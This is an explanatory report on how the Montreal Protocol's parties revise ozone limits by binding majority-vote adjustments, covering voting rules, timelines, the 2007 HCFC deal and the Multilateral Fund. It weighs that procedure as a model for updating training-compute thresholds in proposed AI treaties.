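# Montreal Protocol adjustments as a model for revising AI compute thresholds by majority vote

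## Background: how treaties change, and what a compute threshold is

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Its parties are 197 states and the European Union. Unlike most treaties, it allows its parties to tighten many of its limits by a decision at a regular meeting, by vote if necessary, and the decision binds every party, including any that voted against it.

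Many draft treaties on advanced AI rely on a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model before a licence, an inspection or a ban applies. The right threshold is unlikely to stay the same for long, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is one possible model for changing it. The case for borrowing that procedure rests on analogy, because no treaty with a compute threshold is in force.

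### How a treaty change comes to bind a state

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text to signal support, and the state later ratifies it by formally declaring its consent to be bound. The declaration goes to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and notifies the parties of changes. For the ozone treaties, that is the UN Secretary-General. Ratification usually involves domestic politics. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it, and many other countries require an act of parliament. Negotiators also set the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven and took effect quickly, on 1 January 1989, after being signed in September 1987.

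Changing a treaty normally means repeating this whole process. Under the default rule, codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (not to be confused with the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone), an agreement to amend a treaty does not bind an existing party that has not joined the amending agreement. States have no legislature above them, so their treaty duties come from their own consent, and a state that agreed to the original text has not thereby agreed to a later one.

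The need to ratify every amendment is a small burden for a treaty of broad principles but a large one for a treaty full of technical numbers. Each revision must go through ratification again in every country, and in the meantime some parties are bound by the new numbers and others by the old. For example, in December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, meeting in Doha, adopted an amendment with emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

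States can avoid this problem and preserve the principle of consent by including a clause in the original treaty that makes later decisions of a certain kind binding on them. When they ratify the treaty, they consent in advance to any decision within the clause's limits. The Montreal Protocol works this way. A legislature that approves such a clause gives up its say over those decisions, so it will want to know exactly which ones the clause covers.

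### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), very stable gases used in refrigeration and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere, break apart under ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985, 20 countries, including most of the big CFC producers, signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Convention created a framework for negotiating limits on chemicals but set none itself. The Montreal Protocol set limits in 1987.

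The Protocol's limits apply to controlled substances, which are the chemicals listed in its annexes. Annex A lists the main CFCs (Group I) and the halons, which are used to extinguish fires (Group II). Other annexes list further CFCs and solvents, the less damaging hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that replaced CFCs in many uses, the pesticide methyl bromide, and the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The limits do not cover a chemical that is in no annex, even if it is very harmful.

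The limits fall on countries, and each government decides how to pass them on to its own companies. They cover production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A government can therefore calculate its consumption from factory and customs records, without counting appliances such as refrigerators. The parties also weight each tonne by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much harm it does compared with a standard CFC. A hundred tonnes of a CFC with a potential of 1.0 count as 100, while a hundred tonnes of an HCFC with a potential of 0.05 count as 5. The limit applies to the weighted total for each group of gases, which the treaty calls a "calculated level", so a government can choose which gases in a group to cut first.

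The first schedule looks modest now. The 1987 version of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required each party to hold its consumption of the Annex A CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties could cancel the last cut by a two-thirds vote, provided the states in the majority also accounted for two-thirds of the parties' consumption of those gases. So the negotiators had accepted voting on numbers from the start, at least as a way to cancel a cut.

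Article 5 gives developing countries later deadlines. It was meant for those that used little of the chemicals to begin with, less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Developed countries had to end CFC production and consumption by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while these countries, known as Article 5 parties, had until 2010. A Multilateral Fund helps them pay for the change. At one count they made up 147 of the 196 parties, so their support matters a great deal when the parties vote.

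The parties can change all this in two ways, by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the controls on substances already listed: how much each party must cut, by when, and how heavily each substance counts toward the total. Under paragraph 9 of the current version of UNEP's *Article 2*, it binds all parties without ratification. An amendment changes the text of the treaty, which is necessary to add a new substance, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The parties often use both at once. According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, they adopted adjustments and an amendment at their second meeting, in 1990, and again at their fourth, in 1992. Each meeting therefore produced some obligations that would bind every party and others that a state could ratify late or never.

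### Training compute and compute thresholds

To train an AI model, a developer runs a very large amount of arithmetic over a very large amount of data, and in the process sets the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work. The two are related in the obvious way:

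training compute = operations per second × seconds of training

A cluster that sustains 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so two proposed thresholds that look close can differ greatly.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for such thresholds and the reasons behind them. One reason is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. The other is that the most advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, so governments have some hope of finding and counting them, and that developers can estimate a training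 run's compute before starting it.

A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, and its defenders mostly present it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the later refinement of the model (post-training) and the compute it uses to answer questions. Compute thresholds survive in large part because the alternatives are harder to use. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and a model's capabilities are hard to predict before it exists.

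Some governments have already put compute thresholds into law. Under *Article 51* of its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in a class of models with systemic risk and brings extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to place a model below the threshold in that class. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

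In the United States the usual threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California and New York each enacted a law with the same number later that year.

None of these laws forbids training a model above the threshold, but the treaty proposals go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specified a numerical threshold. The four are a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

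| Law or proposal | Training compute | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (enacted 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |
| New York, RAISE Act (enacted 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety-protocol and incident-reporting duties |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition; monitoring starts at 10²² |
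| Al Ramiah and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition; licensing starts at 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre (proposal) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition; licensing starts at 10²⁵ |

The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, even though their proponents broadly agree about the danger. Thresholds also vary within a single author's work. Miotti co-wrote a 2023 treaty proposal with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* does not require a licence until 10²⁵. These figures are judgments, partly about risk and probably partly about what governments and companies might accept, rather than scientific findings about where danger begins.

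Some proposals also set more than one kind of limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training above a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would cap the speed of computing clusters at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre at 10²⁰. A cluster running continuously at Miotti's cap would take more than three years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which training becomes illegal, so a vote to raise only the total might change very little.

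A fixed threshold becomes outdated mainly because algorithms improve. Developers can then reach a given capability with less training compute, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a model well above it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering dangerous capabilities.

The ozone treaty's weights estimate a fixed quantity. Scientists may revise the estimate, but a tonne of a given CFC does the same harm to the ozone layer in 2026 as it did in 1987. The capability that developers can get from 10²⁵ FLOP, by contrast, changes over time. There is also pressure to raise the compute threshold as well as to lower it. As chips get cheaper and developers spend more, a growing number of fairly ordinary models will exceed any fixed threshold, and a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading models will be tempted to raise it.

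The EU has already had trouble keeping its compute threshold current. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, that it reflected the technology of 2023, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, and it can do this by delegated act, without passing a new law. A fast procedure therefore doesn't guarantee a fast update, even when one institution is in charge and has no foreign governments to persuade.

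### Where an AI treaty stands

No AI treaty containing a compute threshold is in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it contains no compute threshold. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has also backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

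On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN's own account carried by allAfrica, lists the intended contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it to put these into practice. The list includes no limit on compute, and the immediate request was only for states to begin discussions. Participants in Bridgetown discussed computing power as something poorer countries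 lack, and they proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have access to a basic amount.

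## How an adjustment is made, from proposal to entry into force

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets out the whole procedure in four clauses. Clause (a) lists what the parties may change, clause (b) sets the notice period, clause (c) sets the voting rule, and clause (d) makes the result binding and fixes when it takes effect. Since 1987, the parties have widened clause (a) and rewritten the voting rule in clause (c), but the sequence of steps has not changed.

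### What the parties may change

The current text of the Protocol, published by UNEP, allows the parties to revise the ozone-depleting potentials in the annexes by adjustment. They may also revise global warming potentials, which measure how much a tonne of gas warms the climate compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide and became relevant when the parties added HFCs to the treaty. Most importantly, they may change the limits on production and consumption of controlled substances and decide the "scope, amount and timing" of any change. They cannot add a substance by adjustment, because Article 2(10) reserves that for amendments.

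Some of the ozone-depleting potentials that the parties can adjust began as guesses. In 1990 the parties were about to list more CFCs in a new Annex B, and UNEP's *Proposed Adjustments and Amendments to the Control Measures of the Montreal Protocol* (1990) acknowledged that the potential of 1.0 given to each was arbitrary. UNEP's executive director suggested calling the values provisional and extending Article 2(9) to cover Annex B. The parties accepted the extension, so they could list the chemicals first and correct the numbers later without another round of ratification.

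The wording on limits covers "adjustments and reductions", which suggests that an adjustment need not be a reduction. The 1987 version referred to reductions "from 1986 levels", and the parties deleted those words in 1990, when they gave the newly listed chemicals a 1989 baseline.

Any adjustment must be based on the assessments required by Article 6, which expert panels carry out at least every four years. UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990) named the panels' reports as the basis of the proposals for the 1990 changes, and the scientific panel had found an urgent need for controls well beyond the existing ones. However, Article 2(9) does not oblige the parties to follow the experts' recommendations, and it gives no outside body the job of checking. At the 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. The European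 Commission's representative accepted the schedule only reluctantly, complaining that it gave the ozone layer too little protection.

### Notice, consensus and the vote

The Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, must send any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Governments can use the time to consult their industries and decide on a position.

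Proposals must be submitted by a deadline, but their numbers can change afterwards. In March 1990, three months before the London meeting, the draft in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* still had alternative figures in square brackets. The first cut in CFCs could come in 1992 or 1993, and it could be to 80 per cent or 50 per cent of the 1986 level. One delegation objected that last-minute proposals could severely complicate the decision in London. Several others replied that proposals on the same subjects had been circulated in time. The parties revised the drafts in London and adopted them on the last day, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). In practice, a government gets six months' notice of the subject but perhaps only a few days' notice of the final number. This seems hard to avoid, because negotiators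 need to be able to change a proposal.

At the meeting, the parties must first "make every effort" to reach consensus, which in treaty practice means a decision to which no party formally objects. They may vote only once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. Article 2(9) contains no test for when those efforts are exhausted and no minimum period of negotiation, so the parties must judge this for themselves. In London they adopted everything by consensus, so they didn't have to make that judgment.

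If the parties do vote, an adjustment needs two-thirds of those present and voting. That majority must include more than half of the Article 5 parties voting and more than half of the other parties voting. The details are in UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, which also apply to meetings under the Protocol. Each state has one vote. The EU may cast one vote for each of its member states in the treaty, but only if those states do not vote themselves. Two-thirds of all parties must be present for any decision.

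Abstentions don't count, because "present and voting" covers only parties that vote yes or no. If 150 parties attend and 60 abstain, 60 of the remaining 90 can adopt an adjustment, provided they have a majority in each group. The parties normally vote by show of hands, but any one of them can insist on a secret ballot.

### Binding on every party

Once an adjustment is adopted, the depositary notifies all parties. The adjustment enters into force six months after the date of that notice, unless the decision sets a different date. No party has a right to opt out of it by objecting.

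As early as March 1990, the chairman of the legal drafting group told governments that adjustments would automatically bind all parties, even those that had not joined the amended Protocol. In its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, the Council of the European Communities noted that the London meeting had produced an adjustment and an amendment, and that only the amendment needed approval.

The Protocol also forbids reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty. An adjustment therefore binds even a state that votes against it or does not vote, as Gallagher (1992) pointed out in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the Protocol altogether. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the adjustment would probably still bind it for a while.

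Article 4 of the Protocol includes an opt-out procedure. It provides for lists of products containing controlled substances, which parties must refuse to import from states outside the Protocol, but each list binds only the parties that have not objected to it. Article 2(9) has no such procedure, which suggests that the negotiators deliberately left it out.

An adjustment binds "all parties", but a state that has never ratified the amendment adding a group of substances has no limits on those substances to adjust. Article 2(11) also lets any party adopt stricter measures than an adjustment requires. In London, for example, a group of governments announced that they would phase out the main CFCs by 1997, three years ahead of the schedule they had just agreed.

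Gallagher described Article 2(9) as a departure from the usual rule of consent. She found a few precedents, including the rules for aircraft over the high seas under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. The United States had strongly objected to a similar idea in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allowed certain changes to its seabed mining system to bind every party once three-quarters of them had ratified. In 1982 President Reagan called such provisions incompatible with the American treaty process, which requires the Senate's consent. Yet the United States joined the Montreal Protocol only a few years later, and Gallagher noted that Article 2(9) did not seem to have attracted much attention among the negotiators. One plausible explanation is that the seabed clause allowed states to rewrite a whole system for exploiting minerals, while an adjustment could only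 change figures for chemicals that the Senate had already agreed to control.

### Why the voting rule changed in 1990

Under the original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and these had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. The London Amendment, set out in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), kept the two-thirds vote but replaced the consumption test with a majority in each of the two groups.

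| | 1987 rule | Rule under the London Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall vote | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of parties present and voting |
| Extra condition | Those in favour account for at least half of all parties' consumption | Those in favour include a majority of Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting |
| Who can block | More than a third of those voting, or parties with more than half of consumption | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group's voters |

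The old rule gave the large consumers a veto, which they could use even by staying away, because the test counted the consumption of all parties, not just those voting. By Gallagher's figures, developing countries had over 75 per cent of the world's population but less than 16 per cent of its consumption of ozone-depleting substances, so even if they all voted together they could neither meet the consumption test nor stop others from meeting it.

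The two-thirds requirement also gave developing countries little protection. About thirty of the 54 parties represented in London were industrialised countries. Voting together, they would have needed only about six developing countries to pass an adjustment over the objections of the rest.

This mattered because the countries the treaty most needed to attract were still outside it. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, reminded the London meeting that two of the non-parties, China and India, together had over a third of the world's population. One study of India's costs projected that its unrestrained consumption of ozone-depleting substances would double between 1990 and 1996 and reach four and a half times the 1990 level by 2010. A rule that let rich countries tighten the limits more or less by themselves made joining less attractive.

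The March 1990 drafts contain two ways of dealing with the problem. The first kept the consumption test and also required the support of two-thirds of the Article 5 parties voting. The second deleted the consumption test, leaving only a two-thirds vote. The question was still open in late May. The final text looks like a compromise. Developing countries got a separate group vote, but with a threshold of half instead of two-thirds. Industrialised countries gave up the consumption test and got a group vote of their own.

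Gallagher attributes the change to greater concern for developing countries with low consumption. The rest of the London package fits that explanation. The parties applied the same double majority to decisions about the new Multilateral Fund and gave each group seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee. According to UNEP's record, India's delegate said after the amendment was adopted that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification, and China joined a year later. Neither delegate singled out the voting rule, though, and the promise of money probably mattered more.

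The new rule's separate majorities were introduced to safeguard developing countries, but now that most of the world has joined, they mainly protect developed ones. If 147 Article 5 parties and 48 developed countries all vote, an adjustment needs 130 votes. The Article 5 parties could supply these alone, so under a plain two-thirds rule the developed countries could not block an adjustment. Because the new rule also requires a majority of developed countries, any 24 of the 48 can block one. The required majority of Article 5 parties adds nothing when everyone votes, since even with all 48 developed countries in favour, reaching 130 takes 82 of the 147, which is already more than half. The EU's 27 members all belong to the developed group and can supply or withhold its majority on their own.

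The parties could not make this change by adjustment, because Article 2(9) does not cover the voting rule. They needed an amendment, which did not enter into force until August 1992, so the old rule still governed the adjustments adopted in London. One of those adjustments had to meet a stricter requirement because it altered the final 50 per cent cut in CFCs, which could be changed only with the support of parties representing two-thirds of consumption. The chairman of the legal drafting group had warned the parties about this in March, but they reached consensus and did not have to count votes.

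### The 1997 adjustments as a calendar

In September 1997, the ninth Meeting of the Parties, in Montreal, adopted adjustments covering the pesticide methyl bromide and the way developing countries calculate their production limits for some older chemicals.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 15 March 1997 | Last day for the Secretariat to send proposals to the parties |
| 3–6 June 1997 | The parties' working group meets in Nairobi |
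| 9–15 September 1997 | The working group meets again in Montreal |
| 15–17 September 1997 | The Meeting of the Parties adopts the adjustments |
| 5 December 1997 | The depositary notifies the parties |
| 4 June 1998 | The adjustments enter into force |

The first date is calculated by counting back six months from the opening of the meeting. The date of the notice comes from the notice itself, the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), and the last date comes from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997). A header on one published copy of the notice gives 5 June instead, probably because the six months were counted differently. The same header lists the adjustments as not in force for the United States. That looks like a mistake, because the United States was a party to the Protocol, though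 it had not yet ratified the amendment adopted at the same meeting.

The process took nearly 15 months from the deadline for proposals to entry into force. The two six-month periods account for twelve of those months. Most of the rest is the eleven weeks between adoption and the depositary's notice, although Article 2(9) requires the depositary to notify the parties "forthwith". The notice included the text in six languages, which may explain part of the delay.

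Other years were similar or slower. The parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to a treaty compendium from the US Marine Mammal Commission. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records that the next set, from November 1992, took effect on 22 September 1993. Counting back six months puts the notice in March 1993, about four months after the meeting.

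The parties could bring an adjustment into force sooner by writing an earlier date into their decision. The notice period for proposals has no such exception, so even an urgent adjustment must wait six months before the meeting can adopt it.

The limits in an adjustment also have their own start dates, so companies do not have to change what they do on the day it enters into force. The first methyl bromide cut in the 1997 adjustments, to 75 per cent of the 1991 level, applied from 1 January 1999, almost seven months after the adjustments entered into force and more than 21 months after the deadline for proposals.

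The amendment from the same meeting took longer. It needed twenty ratifications and did not enter into force until November 1999.

### Adjustments and ordinary decisions

The parties also take many decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments, on matters such as budgets, reporting and exemptions. These are easy to confuse with adjustments because the parties number all decisions in one series. In 1997, for example, the adjustments were Decisions IX/1, IX/2 and IX/3, and Decision IX/4 adopted the amendment. To identify an adjustment, one has to check whether the text of the decision invokes Article 2(9).

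Ordinary decisions are easier to take than adjustments. Under UNEP's rules, decisions on matters of substance generally need two-thirds of the parties present and voting but not a majority in each group, except for decisions about the Multilateral Fund. Ordinary decisions do not have to rest on an Article 6 assessment or meet the six-month notice rule. A proposal generally has to reach delegations only by the day before the session, and the meeting's president can waive even that deadline for changes to the proposal.

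Ordinary decisions of the parties can still have large effects on the limits. The 1990 adjustments required parties to end production and consumption of halons, which are used to fight fires, by 2000, but let the parties permit whatever was necessary for "essential uses" with no adequate alternative. The parties were to identify those uses in a separate decision before 1993 and review that decision at later meetings. The 1997 adjustments contain a similar exemption for "critical uses" of methyl bromide. In both cases an adjustment set the limit at zero, and ordinary decisions then determined how much a party could produce or consume above it.

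The legal force of ordinary decisions is less certain than that of adjustments. Article 2(9) expressly makes adjustments binding on all parties but does not cover ordinary decisions, and a US court has declined to treat some of those decisions as enforceable law.

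## What the parties have used adjustments for since 1990

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. The Ozone Secretariat's official list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, lists five in the 1990s, one in 2007 and one in 2018. The table gives the main changes from each meeting. Percentages are the share of a baseline amount that a country may still produce or consume, and "developing countries" means Article 5 parties.

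| Meeting | In force | Substance | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 7 March 1991 | Main CFCs | 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| London, 1990 | 7 March 1991 | Halons | Freeze from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 22 September 1993 | Main CFCs | Zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 22 September 1993 | Halons | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 |
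| Copenhagen, 1992 | 22 September 1993 | Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 5 August 1996 | Methyl bromide, developed countries | Freeze from 1995 | Zero from 2010 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 5 August 1996 | HCFCs, developing countries | None | Freeze from 2016, zero from 2040 |
| Montreal, 1997 | June 1998 | Methyl bromide, developed countries | Zero from 2010 | Zero from 2005 |
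| Montreal, 1997 | June 1998 | Methyl bromide, developing countries | Freeze from 2002 | 80% from 2005, zero from 2015 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 28 July 2000 | CFCs made in developed countries for developing ones | 15% of 1986 production, with no end date | Falling steps, zero from 2010 |
| Montreal, 2007 | 14 May 2008 | HCFCs, developing countries | Freeze from 2016, zero from 2040 | Freeze from 2013, zero from 2030 except for some servicing |
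| Quito, 2018 | 21 June 2019 | HCFCs still allowed after the phase-out | Servicing of cooling equipment only | Three further uses allowed |

Some adjustments were very small. Each developed country's HCFC limit was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and in Vienna the parties lowered that percentage. The legal text, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight". For a country that had consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, this lowered the limit by 300 tonnes.

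The other HCFC entry for Vienna is odder, because there was no earlier limit to adjust. When the parties added HCFCs to the Protocol in 1992, they set limits only for developed countries and agreed to use Article 2(9) to set the developing countries' schedule by 1996. So negotiators can leave a number out of a treaty and add it later without another round of ratification, if the treaty allows it.

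### CFCs: from half to zero

Under the 1987 schedule, developed countries could have kept consuming CFCs at half the 1986 level indefinitely. That schedule looked inadequate by March 1988, when an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. The same month, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

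The parties sped up the CFC phaseout, but the largest producers had already committed to a faster one. In February 1992, after new measurements suggested that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, President Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995. European Community ministers agreed to the same deadline a few weeks later. In November the parties met in Copenhagen and adopted it for all developed countries, with an exemption for essential uses.

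The two accelerations greatly reduced the CFCs that developed countries could consume. For a country that consumed 100 units in 1986, the 1987 schedule would have allowed 655 units in total from 1995 through 2005. The London schedule would have allowed 145, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed 25, all in 1995.

In Vienna the parties confirmed a later timetable for developing countries, which would freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. Factories in developed countries could still make some CFCs for customers in developing countries, and in Beijing the parties scheduled an end to this production too. From 2010 the limit was zero for everyone, but scientists later detected unreported emissions of one of the main CFCs between 2013 and 2019.

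### The 2007 bargain over HCFCs

The Vienna schedule set no limit on HCFCs for developing countries until a freeze in 2016, and required no further cuts until a complete ban in 2040. This was generous to countries whose use was growing fast. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), from a service that covers UN environmental meetings, dates the idea of an earlier phase-out to around 2001, when people noticed that HCFC use in China and India was following the path CFC use had taken. Developing countries strongly opposed the idea.

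When the parties met in Montreal in September 2007, they had six proposals for an earlier phase-out. Mauritania, Mauritius, the Federated States of Micronesia and the United States each submitted one, Argentina and Brazil submitted one jointly, and so did Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Five of these nine governments were Article 5 parties, so the pressure came from developing countries as well as rich ones. But Kuwait called an accelerated phase-out unrealistic, citing the rapid growth of Asian cities and the lack of alternative technologies. China, the largest producer and the main opponent, objected to the economic cost. Russia wanted the economic and technical effects assessed first.

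The parties discussed the proposals in an open group on the Monday (the Bulletin also mentions a Tuesday session). From Tuesday to Friday a smaller group of them negotiated in private, with advice from the treaty's expert panel on technology, representatives of the Multilateral Fund and a German development agency. They argued mainly about the baseline and the money.

The baseline is the amount from which the cuts are measured. The United States suggested using 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. A year's difference matters when consumption is growing. If a country's use stood at 100 in 2007 and rose by 10 per cent a year, its average would be about 116 for 2008 and 2009 and about 127 for 2009 and 2010, so the later baseline would make every subsequent limit 10 per cent higher. A baseline in the future also gives a government some reason to let consumption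 rise before the counting starts.

The negotiators agreed that developing countries would get the later baseline and accept deeper cuts in return. The legal text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007), sets the limits shown in the right-hand column below.

| From | Developing countries' limit, 1995 schedule | Developing countries' limit, 2007 schedule |
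|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | Average of 2009 and 2010 (the baseline) |
| 2015 | None | 90% of baseline |
| 2016 | 2015 level | 90% of baseline |
| 2020 | 2015 level | 65% of baseline |
| 2025 | 2015 level | 32.5% of baseline |
| 2030 | 2015 level | Zero, plus an average of 2.5% a year for servicing |
| 2040 | Zero | Zero |

The servicing allowance is for repairing refrigerators and air conditioners that already exist in 2030. It is an average over ten years, so a country may use more of it early and less later.

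Even if a developing country's consumption had stopped growing in 2010, the old schedule would have let it consume 27 years' worth of HCFCs between 2013 and 2039, while the new one allows less than 12. With continued growth the gap would have been much wider, because the old freeze would have capped consumption at whatever level the country had reached by 2015.

The adjustment changed less for developed countries than the new phase-out date suggests. The Bulletin describes their phase-out as moving from 2030 to 2020, which is formally correct, but the old schedule already cut their consumption to 0.5 per cent from 2020 and restricted that to servicing existing equipment. The new schedule sets the limit at zero from 2020 but still allows 0.5 per cent for servicing until 2030. The real reductions were in consumption between 2010 and 2014, for which the adjustment lowered their limit from 35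 to 25 per cent of the baseline, and in production, which had previously been subject only to a freeze.

China accepted the deal and promised to meet the targets, but stressed that alternatives had to be safe and affordable. Russia said the schedule would be difficult for it but did not try to block the deal. The meeting adopted the adjustment on Friday night.

The Bulletin gives several reasons why the opposition gave way. The United States was unusually keen, partly because HCFCs also warm the climate and it wanted to show action on climate change outside the UN climate talks. Estimates of the climate benefit ranged from 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developing countries expected the Multilateral Fund to have little left to pay for once CFCs were phased out in 2010, and new obligations would keep the money coming.

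The parties have been willing to enforce the HCFC limits. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties because it had repeatedly failed to cut production and consumption as promised. This was the first such suspension under the Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and the parties agreed to it with little discussion.

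### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of switching away from a controlled substance. Developed countries provide most of the money, and the parties agree on a new sum every three years.

In 2007, money from the Fund was almost a condition of the adjustment. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the funding and the new limits, but they got something looser. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agree to the earlier phase-out on several understandings, including that funding "shall be stable and sufficient" to meet all agreed incremental costs. They also told the Fund's executive committee to change two of its rules. One had excluded factories built after 1995 from funding, and the other concerned factories that had already received help to convert from CFCs to HCFCs and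 would now have to convert again.

The parties promised money only in the decision. The annex that changes the treaty contains limits and dates but no funding terms. Developing countries are therefore bound by the limits whatever happens to the Fund. But in Article 5 the parties acknowledge that these countries' ability to comply depends on financial help, and a country that cannot comply because the help has fallen short can put its case to the parties before facing any penalty.

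The promise has held up reasonably well, but under growing strain. The parties gave the Fund $470 million for 2006 to 2008 and a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, although about half of the later sum was unspent money carried over. When the parties drew up terms for the next funding study in November 2025, some delegates objected even to the word "stable" because it might create false expectations, but the word stayed in. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the United States argued repeatedly that the last sum had been too high.

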